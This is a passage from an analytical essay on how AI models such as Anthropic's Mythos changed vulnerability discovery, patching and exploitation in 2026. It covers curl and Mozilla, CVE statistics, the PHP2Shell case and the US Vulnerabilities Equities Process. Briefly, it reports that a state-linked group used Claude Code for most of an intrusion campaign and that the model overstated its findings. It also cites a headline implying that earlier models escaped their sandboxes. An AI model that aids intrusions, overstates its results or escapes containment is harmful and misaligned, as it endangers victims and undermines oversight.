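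Mozilla also had enough people to deal with the results. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Even a tenth of these reports would overwhelm a volunteer maintainer.

According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the flaws "finite" and thought defenders could "finally find them all." This is the optimistic end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where the defender runs out of flaws to find. Mozilla's developers wrote in May that they had not yet reached that point.

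### What curl received

The results for curl were very different. Curl is a free program for transferring data, with more than 20 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions, servers and other devices. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes a Mythos report he received in May in *curl up 2026 summary* and an accompanying post. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Curl's security team spent several hours on them and agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs not presented as vulnerabilities, with barely any false alarms.

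Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He had already scanned curl with tools from AISLE and ZeroPath and with OpenAI's Codex Security. Over eight to ten months, those scans led to 200 to 300 fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. He acknowledges that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find. The curl scan therefore mainly tested how much Mythos could add after several good AI tools had checked the code. It added very little, but that is weaker evidence of what it could find in software that nobody has scanned.

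The Mythos scan must also have missed a good number of curl's flaws. In late May Stenberg expected the year's published CVEs to reach 30 by midsummer, and by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Roughly 50 of them therefore came to light after the scan, though some may be in newer code. In October the project brought a release forward because of what *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) called "a rather significant flaw". If one of the most carefully checked programs in the world still yields flaws at this rate, it may take a long time to "finally find them all".

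Curl then joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results straight to their maintainers. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once on November 5.

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

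Following the advice in the completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 percent, identified a real problem, almost exactly the share that Anthropic's reviewers had judged valid in May. The success rate falls to 11 percent if only security flaws are counted, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

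Mozilla and curl's team also judge flaws differently. Mozilla assumes that certain kinds of memory error could be exploited with enough effort and doesn't spend time checking. Curl's team considers whether the flaw could realistically hurt anybody. Mozilla's approach is safer when an organization has a hundred people to write fixes, but curl's makes more sense for a small team that has to decide what to do first.

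AI-written reports used to be a nuisance mainly because they were wrong, though maintainers could close them without writing a fix. More than 15 percent of submissions to curl's bug bounty were once real vulnerabilities, but Stenberg writes that the rate plummeted in 2025 as people sent in more AI "slop". Curl closed the bounty. Since about March 2026 the reports have been detailed and mostly good, and by May they were arriving at more than one a day, twice as often as in 2025. Stenberg now spends almost all his days on them.

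### From a flaw to an exploit

Turning a flaw into an exploit is still much harder than finding it. Pluralsight's *What is Claude Mythos?* cites a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The model caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity grades and a handful in the next two. It reached the top grade, full control of the program's execution, in ten cases, about once for every sixty of the mildest crashes. More attempts might have improved the ratio.

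Ten takeovers of fully patched programs is still a lot by the standards of human researchers. Mythos also wrote an exploit for wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly imitate a bank's website. The maintainers have patched that flaw.

Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that XBOW, a security company that sells automated hacking tests, found Mythos excellent at discovering vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them. Like other models, Mythos did much worse without access to the running website or program. An attacker can install a copy of open-source software to practice on, but this is harder with a utility's custom control system.

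Good design also makes flaws harder to exploit. Firefox runs the part that displays web pages in a sandbox, which limits what an intruder can do after breaking into it. An attacker generally needs to combine several flaws to get out. Mozilla's records of the AI searches contained many attempts at one kind of escape, all of which failed because the developers had already changed the browser's design to prevent it. One such change can protect users more than many individual patches, and it still protects them when the next flaw appears.

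A count of severe flaws therefore overstates how many ways an attacker has to get in. But flaws that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination, and the Linux example shows that a model can combine them without help. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. This is weak evidence about what Mythos could exploit, because Anthropic gives maintainers time to fix flaws before making them public.

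### Repair

By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that "almost none" of the flaws had a patch and that he couldn't make sense of the data without more details. Anthropic explained that most reports were less than 90 days old, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that many maintainers were already overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

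By November, the 90-day explanation no longer applied to the early reports. Unannounced fixes might still account for part of the gap, and some maintainers had presumably decided, as curl's had, that a finding didn't matter for security. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks on average to patch, but that average must exclude flaws still waiting for a patch.

VulnCheck notes that Anthropic's ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings between September 8 and November 2, but only 15 fixes. The ledger seems to be out of date, since Anthropic's dashboard showed patched flaws rising by 208, from 421 in September to 629 in November. Neither VulnCheck nor Anthropic has reconciled the two records, but even 208 fixes in two months is slow compared with nearly 12,000 new findings.

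Companies repair their own code faster. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to help patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its launch. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies not having to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It hasn't said how many of the patches were correct. When Zhang and colleagues tried Anthropic's coding agent on the AI Cyber Challenge flaws, many of its patches passed every automatic test but were still wrong.

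The companies keep people involved for this reason. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that customers could start using Mythos's successor in Claude Security in August, but that a person must approve every patch. Google DeepMind's repair agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, up to October 2025, and researchers reviewed each one. At curl, some of the OSS Scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix.

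Anthropic also launched a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. The fund provides credits for using Claude, which can help write and test patches, but the credits don't pay maintainers to read those patches.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft tried sending maintainers fewer reports. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model did the first scan and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The six projects were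 AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had made it into an official release. Anthropic says it counts a flaw as patched when maintainers have "created and released" a fix, so 14 percent may be the fairer figure to compare with Anthropic's 12 percent. The pilot was small, and its projects were already receiving money from a GitHub security fund. Still, fixing more than half of the reported flaws is a good result for maintainers with little time.

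Checking took about two days per project. If all seven researchers worked on it full-time, that was 84 working days in total, or most of a day per report. If only one did, it was about an hour per report. An ImageMagick maintainer said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting a fix. The pilot moved some of this work from volunteers to Microsoft's paid staff, and a government could pay for the same kind of help.

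### Cheaper models

Defenders and attackers can do much of this without a restricted model. Mozilla found what it called an impressive number of unknown flaws with Opus 4.6 before it had access to Mythos. Stubbings (2026), in *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities*, used an open-source agent from GitHub that anyone can run on their own app. Stenberg thinks all modern AI models are good at finding flaws. Schneier denies that Mythos is better at it than the others, which probably goes too far. XBOW, which tested many models, called Mythos a "significant step up" on its test of web exploits, and Mozilla wrote that each model upgrade had made its whole system more effective. But a defender with unscanned code would gain a great deal from any modern model.

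XBOW's research from August, which Johnson summarizes, found that mid-priced models had become useful for many hacking tasks. These models included Grok 4.5 from xAI and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six months earlier, such models had tended to get lost in moderately complex tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by then no longer the company's strongest model, missed 10 percent of vulnerabilities, while GPT-5 had missed 40 percent. GPT-5.5 did better without seeing a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it. This matters for attackers, who often can't see the source code of a website they want to break into.

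A cheap model can also make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. Suppose an expensive model finds a way into a program 60 percent of the time at $100 per attempt, while a cheap one succeeds 20 percent of the time at $10 per attempt. For $100, the cheap model gets ten attempts and an 89 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. In practice they won't be fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

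The strongest models may be less expensive to use than people assume. Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies charge for AI. A group that shared information found 266 using 27 million tokens. Johnson writes that few people or organizations could afford such research. But Mythos Preview's highest listed price was $125 per million tokens, so if the numbers are right, the larger run cost less than $3,400, or about $13 per flaw. Many attackers would have more trouble getting access to the models than paying for them.

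The same research found that agents often act alike in situations where different people would act differently. This gives some support to the idea that defenders and attackers with similar models will find the same flaws, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers were studying how agents cooperate, not comparing the flaws that separate searchers found.

The most capable models are improving as well. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Cheaper models may therefore stay behind the best ones for a long time and still be able to find flaws in most software.

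AI models are less useful for repairing flaws than for finding and exploiting them. Repeated attempts work well when a computer can recognize success, such as when a program crashes or an exploit takes control, but a computer can't reliably recognize a good patch. Running a cheap model ten times on the same flaw may produce one good patch and nine plausible bad ones, and for now a person usually has to choose among them.

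## Who has gained so far, attackers or defenders?

The number of CVEs published in the first ten and a half months of 2026 was more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German summary of reporting by The Register. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Six weeks earlier, Greig's *Google* (2026) had reported that experts expected about 96,000 by the end of the year.

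Microsoft's monthly security releases grew even faster. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, call the 622 flaws Microsoft fixed in its July release a record, but Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, counts 975 Microsoft advisories in September and 1,415 in October. The average before June was about 100 a month.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Anthropic accounts for very few of the year's CVEs, so most of the increase comes from the many other researchers and companies that now search code with AI tools.

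### What the count leaves out

A higher count can be good or bad for defenders, depending on how many of the flaws attackers already knew about. The count also depends on how people record flaws. Mozilla covered hundreds of Firefox flaws with three CVE numbers, while other software makers number each flaw separately. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, links a jump in exploited CVEs since 2024 to a few security firms that began large-scale numbering of flaws in plugins (add-ons) for WordPress, a program for running websites. Attackers may have been using such flaws before anyone numbered them. Some fixes never enter the public records. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and patch quietly.

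### How many flaws attackers used

CISA's list of exploited flaws is a better guide to harm. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), from Cisco's threat research group Talos, compares it with the CVE catalogue. By the end of September, CVEs were up 105 percent on the year before, while additions to CISA's list were up 37 percent. Those additions had already risen 30 percent from 2024 to 2025. If that trend had continued, the increase in AI-found flaws would explain only about 5 percent of the 2026 additions.

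Dontje, who also writes for Talos, reports that attackers had used only 3 of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release. That was about a month after the release, so the number will probably rise.

CISA's list is far from complete, though. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against the real, vulnerable machines it runs as decoys. Garrity found only 12 of these flaws on CISA's list. VulnCheck keeps a longer list of its own, and Google's threat researchers keep a shorter one.

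| Count | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's list, from Rosendahl | January to September | – | Up 37% on the year before |
| Google's, from Greig | January to August | 141 | Monthly rate up 67% on 2025 |
| VulnCheck's, from Garrity | January to June | 495 | Up 10% on the previous six months |
| VulnCheck's, from KIberblick | January to mid-November | 1,363 | Monthly rate since July more than twice the earlier rate |

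The 67 percent comes from comparing Google's monthly average over eight months, when it had 141 flaws, with its monthly average for 2025, when it had 127. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's increase as almost 100 percent, presumably from a different comparison.

The last row is the most worrying. If both of VulnCheck's totals count the same thing, attackers started using about 870 more flaws between July and mid-November, or roughly 195 a month, compared with 83 a month in the first half of the year. Attackers still use about 1.4 percent of published flaws, but the number of published flaws is growing so fast that many more are being exploited. Garrity's report came out in July and Rosendahl's figures stop in September, so neither could show much of this increase. VulnCheck may have added some older attacks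 to its list late, which would make the true rise smaller.

Garrity also checked whether attackers prefer flaws that AI found. Of 1,061 such flaws, attackers had used 14, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same as the share for all flaws. Many of the 1,061 were only weeks or months old, and evidence of an attack often takes longer than that to appear. The result still suggests that AI mostly adds to the number of known flaws and hasn't, so far, found an especially dangerous kind.

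### How soon attacks begin

Attackers are also moving faster, while defenders seem to have slowed down.

| Interval (median) | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a CVE's publication to the first known attack | 120 days | 80 days | Garrity |
| From a CVE's publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5 days | Rapid7 |
| Time to fix a flaw on CISA's list | 32 days | 43 days | Tenable (2026) and Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* |

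The figures in the last row come from the telecom company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which Tenable and Simulint summarize. The second row's data, from the security company Rapid7, end in 2025, and Verizon's probably also predate most of the 2026 flood.

The first two rows differ so much because they cover different flaws. VulnCheck's list includes many that attackers began exploiting months or years after publication, while CISA tends to list flaws that are already causing harm. Rapid7 found that attackers took an average of three days or less to exploit high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The security company CrowdStrike looked at attacks on flaws with published demonstration code, and KIberblick reports that 88 percent of those attacks began within 48 hours of the code's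 release.

Part of the fall from 120 to 80 days could have happened without attackers working any faster. When people publish twice as many flaws, more of the flaws available to attackers are new, so the typical exploited flaw is younger. Garrity also found that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent, so the change isn't coming from more zero-days. Google's researchers similarly attributed the rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk flaws that were already public. They raised the possibility that attackers were using AI to compare patches with older versions of the software.

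Defenders can have little time to fix a flaw after it is disclosed. An AI agent from the research firm Hacktron AI, working without human help, found one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group attacking organizations through the flaw within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. In Verizon's data, even the best-run organizations had 60 to 70 percent of the flaws on CISA's list open after a week.

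Nobody has shown that any of the six groups knew of the BeyondTrust flaw before its disclosure. If none did, this was the kind of loss the patch-lag formula describes. But the flaw would have existed even if Hacktron had never looked, and someone else might have found it and kept it secret.

### Attacks that used AI

In the best-known case, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude's output overstated its findings and sometimes included login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

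These percentages are Anthropic's own, and they measure how much of the work was automated rather than how much of the skill. People still chose the targets. But the case supports Murphy and Stone's argument that a shortage of skilled labor has protected many organizations, because a small team did work that would once have needed a larger one.

AI appeared in 8 percent of the incidents that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, Townsend reports. The true share is probably higher, because investigators can see what an intruder did on the victim's network but usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the code. Counts of exploited flaws would also miss attacks that rely on stolen credentials, like the Government Accountability Office's February example. Verizon found that exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, but they started only 31 percent of breaches.

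AI products have also become targets. Garrity counted 28 flaws in them that were newly exploited in the first half of the year. In attacks on LangFlow, a tool for building AI agents, intruders collected login details, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two critical flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language that runs WordPress and a large part of the web. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and they had gone unnoticed for years. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

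PHP's developers and the finders had planned a coordinated disclosure, but somebody leaked details first. PHP released its fixes on October 21. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws before the release. For a short time, then, attackers knew about two zero-days in software that, according to the security firm Wiz, affected 70 percent of the internet. (This is presumably the share of websites that use PHP, not the share that an attacker could actually have broken into.)

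Website operators around the world, including government agencies and media organizations, took their services offline that day. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, cautions that these shutdowns were precautionary and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the fixes. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes mass patching worldwide.

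*5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the security company WatchTowr observed attempts against both flaws on the day of the release, but didn't identify the attackers or establish how many organizations they had compromised. An attempt may be only a scan for vulnerable servers. Without a count of victims, it is hard to say how badly defenders fared.

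Either way, defenders benefited less than they should have from finding the flaws first. The finders of a flaw in such widely used software need to warn many organizations in advance, and each warning is another chance for a leak. Suppose each organization independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent, and with 200 it is about 87 percent.

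### November's Java flaw

Less than a month later, the New York Times reported a major flaw in Java, another widely used programming language. Hendrix and Faler, writing for Tech Policy Press on November 18, cite it as another example of AI finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them, and repeat the Times's estimate that about 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies use Java. They report no attacks, but they wrote a day after the Times article, too early to tell whether attackers would use the flaw. Judging by the BeyondTrust flaw, the first week or two after disclosure matter most.

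Java may prove harder to patch than PHP. Companies often build it into large internal systems and have to find each copy before they can update it. Dontje describes this problem with Log4j, a Java component in which a severe flaw was discovered in 2021. Nearly every organization's software contained Log4j, but inventories didn't list it, so defenders had to work out whether they used it before they could start repairs.

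### What it costs to keep up

The large number of vulnerability reports burdens maintainers first. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public and reserved its private channel for more serious ones. More than 90 percent of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, hopes that more people will help assess and fix minor flaws if everybody can see them. Attackers can see them too, but he evidently thinks that saving maintainers' time matters more than hiding flaws that are of little use to an attacker.

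Even a finished fix may not reach users. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looks for projects that have corrected a flaw in their working copy of the code but not in their latest release. This would happen if Barograph's maintainer fixed the missing length check but forgot to publish a new version. An attacker could then learn about the flaw from the public fix before users had a corrected version to install.

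In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi said his searches had found thousands of such gaps, many in well-known projects. Maintainers generally knew they were fixing a security flaw. But copying a fix into each supported version is mostly manual work, and small teams tend to put new features first. Nobody has published a check of how many of these gaps an attacker could use. Even so, Wolf and Cochran found a similar delay in their pilot at GitHub and Microsoft, where most of the finished fixes had not reached official releases by mid-November.

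Software made of many parts has to be fixed in the right order. According to a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, summarized by Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, each affected component needs its own patch and release. If Barograph used a faulty compression library, the library would need a new release first, then Barograph, and then the controller that runs the pumps. The water utility could install the fix only after the controller's release.

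Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler, who cite CNBC. If each contractor costs $150,000 a year, the bank would spend $150 million a year. Unlike the water utility with its one technician, a big bank can afford this, and it may well be cheaper than a serious break-in.

Hurried patching can also break things. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite the Wall Street Journal's reporting as a sign that rushed patching was partly responsible. Large organizations also have outages in ordinary times, so these five are weak evidence until the organizations explain the causes.

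Fear of such failures already slows patching. The Linux Foundation surveyed 308 people who work on software security, and the most common reason they gave for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28 percent), followed by lack of time (22 percent). OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) adds that 83 percent worried about the work of handling a high volume of updates, and only 44 percent felt prepared for it. The article was written by the chief executive of a company that helped pay for the survey and has an interest in the problem.

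Some defenders have responded by choosing more carefully what to fix first. In June, CISA ordered federal agencies to set deadlines based on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether someone has already broken in. This is a sensible way to deal with 100,000 flaws if attackers use only about 1.4 percent of them. It works less well when the first attack comes before defenders know that attackers will use that flaw.

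### A backlog that shrinks or grows

On Dontje's optimistic reading, most of the new flaws come from old code in widely used products, and AI is working through decades of neglected repairs. Because there is only so much old code, the numbers should level off once developers have cleared the backlog and check new code with AI before releasing it. Linux creator Linus Torvalds saw signs in early November that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to a headline in The Register that Hendrix and Faler cite.

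In the same week, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away and that there wouldn't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Anthropic sells tools for finding flaws, but it also sees what its unreleased models can do.

The CVE catalogue doesn't show a peak yet. It passed 70,000 entries for the year around the end of September, an average of about 260 a day. By mid-November it had added nearly 30,000 more, or over 600 a day. Torvalds could still be right, because entries are often published weeks or months after a report, and reports to Linux could fall while the catalogue is still catching up. But new code could keep the numbers high for longer than Dontje expects. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 58 percent of respondents said they were releasing code faster than security reviewers could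 check it, and 60 percent said AI coding tools had made their software depend on more outside components.

Even if discovery has peaked, the danger to organizations that patch slowly may still be growing. Suppose a hospital can test and install 40 updates a month. If 60 arrive each month for half a year, 120 will be waiting. If arrivals then drop to 30 a month, the hospital will need another year to catch up, and attackers can read about the unfixed flaws the whole time. So Torvalds could be right about maintainers while the hospital is still behind. Rosendahl found that a third of the flaws added to CISA's list in 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier, which suggests that many organizations were behind before the surge in discoveries began.

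Organizations with enough staff to act on the flaws AI finds, such as Mozilla, have probably gained the most so far. Those that patch late are probably worse off, since attackers now exploit more flaws and start sooner. Four measurements would give a firmer answer.

| Measurement | If defenders are clearing the backlog | If fixes arrive too fast to install |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws from repeated, equally thorough searches of the same program | Fall with each search | Could fall or stay high |
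| Flaws that attackers use within a month of publication | Stay level | Rise along with the number of CVEs |
| Share of machines with the fix when the first attack begins | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Break-ins through flaws that already had a fix | Fall | Rise |

Garrity's data cover the second measurement up to June. In the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, nearly the same as the 194 he gives for 2025 and the 196 for 2024. That favored defenders at the time, because far more flaws were available to attack than in the earlier years. VulnCheck's total for mid-November suggests the figure for the second half will be higher.

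The third measurement would be the most useful but is harder to get. Security companies see when attacks begin, and software makers know how many of their customers have installed an update, but they would have to combine their records for each flaw and sector. An average over all machines could look good because phones and browsers update themselves, even if almost no hospital had the fix in time.

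## What does a government do with the flaws it finds?

A government that breaks into foreign computers has a reason not to report some of the flaws it finds. Nobody can install a fix for a flaw that its finder keeps secret, so how much the government's searching helps defenders depends on how many flaws it reports. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide which flaws to report. The "equities" are the competing interests agencies have in a flaw.

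The Obama administration first described the process publicly in 2014, in a blog post after the discovery of Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL. The NSA apparently hadn't known about Heartbleed, according to Columbia University's *On VEP*. The Trump administration published a fuller charter in November 2017, after a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked top-secret NSA attack tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the charter as a response to the demands for openness that followed the leak.

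### How the agencies decide

Under the United States Government (2017) charter, officials should disclose a flaw unless they can demonstrate an overriding interest in using it. Ten departments and agencies sit on the board that decides: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, plus the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense and also runs the secretariat, so an agency with a strong interest in keeping flaws secret handles the board's paperwork. The health department and the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversee hospitals and water systems, have no permanent seat, though other agencies can join a discussion if they have a stake in it.

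Suppose the NSA had found Barograph's missing length check in 2023, two years before the researcher did, and wanted to use it against a foreign airport. It would submit the flaw with a recommendation to keep it secret, and the other agencies would have five business days to object. Homeland Security might object because American water utilities run the same code. If further talks failed, the board would vote, and the losing side could appeal to the National Security Council. If the board voted to disclose the flaw, the government would try to tell the maintainer within seven business days. Otherwise, the board would have to reconsider its decision every year.

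The board is supposed to consider how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to learn of the flaw, and how many machines would remain unpatched a year after a fix is released. It is supposed to weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations, along with the possible damage to American companies and alliances. The charter doesn't specify how much each factor should count.

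Some flaws never reach the board. The charter makes exceptions for partner agreements and sensitive operations, and the details are in a classified annex. A partner might be an allied intelligence service or a company that sells exploits on condition of secrecy. The chair hears about these flaws, but the other members learn only how many each agency has. Flaws that researchers report for quick disclosure also skip the board, since nobody proposes to keep them.

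The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say whether it had used them first. Congress has since required yearly figures on disclosures. The first public count, released in early 2025, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. The government's review board had first considered ten of these in earlier years and presumably kept them for a while. The number of flaws the government still keeps is secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share it discloses.

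### The flaw that escaped

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. It could take over a machine without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and had gathered extraordinary intelligence with it. When the agency learned that someone had stolen its tools, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

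On May 12, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the health service cancelled over 19,000 appointments because of the attack. In June, the NotPetya attack used the same exploit, among other methods, and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. IAPS lists both among the most damaging cyberattacks of the past decade.

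When WannaCry struck, the flaw was an n-day whose fix had been available for 59 days. Only about a third of machines would have had the fix by then, according to Lohn and Jackson's patching curve. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, most machines would have had the fix years before the attack. Windows XP users would have received it as an ordinary update, because Microsoft supported XP until 2014. An earlier fix would also have shown attackers where to look, but they would have had to write their own exploit, whereas the leak gave them a finished one.

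### For and against keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, had previously led the NSA's main hacking unit. He argued that the government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Rival states would keep the flaws they find even if the United States disclosed all of the ones it finds. If outsiders rarely rediscover the flaws an agency keeps, as RAND's estimate suggests, disclosing them also protects fewer people than one might expect.

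CyberSecPolitics (2020), a blog on cyber policy, proposes that the government keep any flaw it buys secret by default. A seller might well insist on this, since a flaw loses most of its value once the software's maker can fix it. But this would reverse the charter's default of disclosure, and an agency could avoid disclosing flaws by buying more of them.

The main argument against keeping flaws is that the agency gets the intelligence while everyone who uses the software carries the risk. If a kept flaw produced intelligence worth $20 million a year, a one-in-500 yearly chance that it would escape and cause another NotPetya would be enough to cancel the benefit. Few flaws could do that much damage, because the attack would have to spread by itself through very common software. So the case for disclosure is much stronger for a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited than for one in a radio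 that only a foreign army uses.

The NSA does disclose valuable flaws. In January 2020 it announced that it had found a critical flaw in Windows 10 and reported it to Microsoft. *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021) says that the flaw could have let attackers read encrypted web traffic and disguise malicious software as Microsoft's own.

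One such announcement can't show how the board usually decides. Kenway and Garcia (2021), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, found that the process lacked accountability, transparency and public trust. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, other critics want private-sector members on the board, agreed standards for assessing flaws, and shorter limits on how long agencies can keep flaws secret.

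### When flaws become cheap

AI weakens the case for keeping any particular flaw. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) predicts that, as discovery speeds up, other people will find and fix the flaws that agencies hold. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year, a flaw has a 75 percent chance of remaining secret for five years. If AI raised the rate to 50 percent, that chance would fall to 3 percent. An agency also loses less by disclosing a flaw if it can easily find a replacement.

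But AI could also lead agencies to keep more flaws. An agency that wants 50 working flaws at the end of the year needs to start with about 53 at the lower rate and 100 at the higher one. It would also have reason to use them sooner, before someone else's AI model finds them. So if AI makes flaws easier to find, agencies could end up with a larger stockpile of flaws that each last less time, and a larger stockpile would be harder to guard.

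The board's yearly review was designed for slower discovery. At the higher rate, outsiders would have found half of the kept flaws before their first review. With a review every three months, they would have found about 16 percent, so critics who want more frequent reviews have a better argument now than in 2017.

The number of flaws is another problem. If a government's AI system found 5,000 flaws a year, the board would have to consider 20 every working day. A sensible solution would be to disclose all flaws automatically unless an agency asks to keep one secret, so the board would only consider disputed cases. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) also say the process needs to change because of AI-found flaws. Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and wrote the 2014 blog post.

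Disclosing thousands of flaws would also add to maintainers' backlog. Somebody would have to remove duplicates, check the rest and decide what to fix first.

### Gold Eagle

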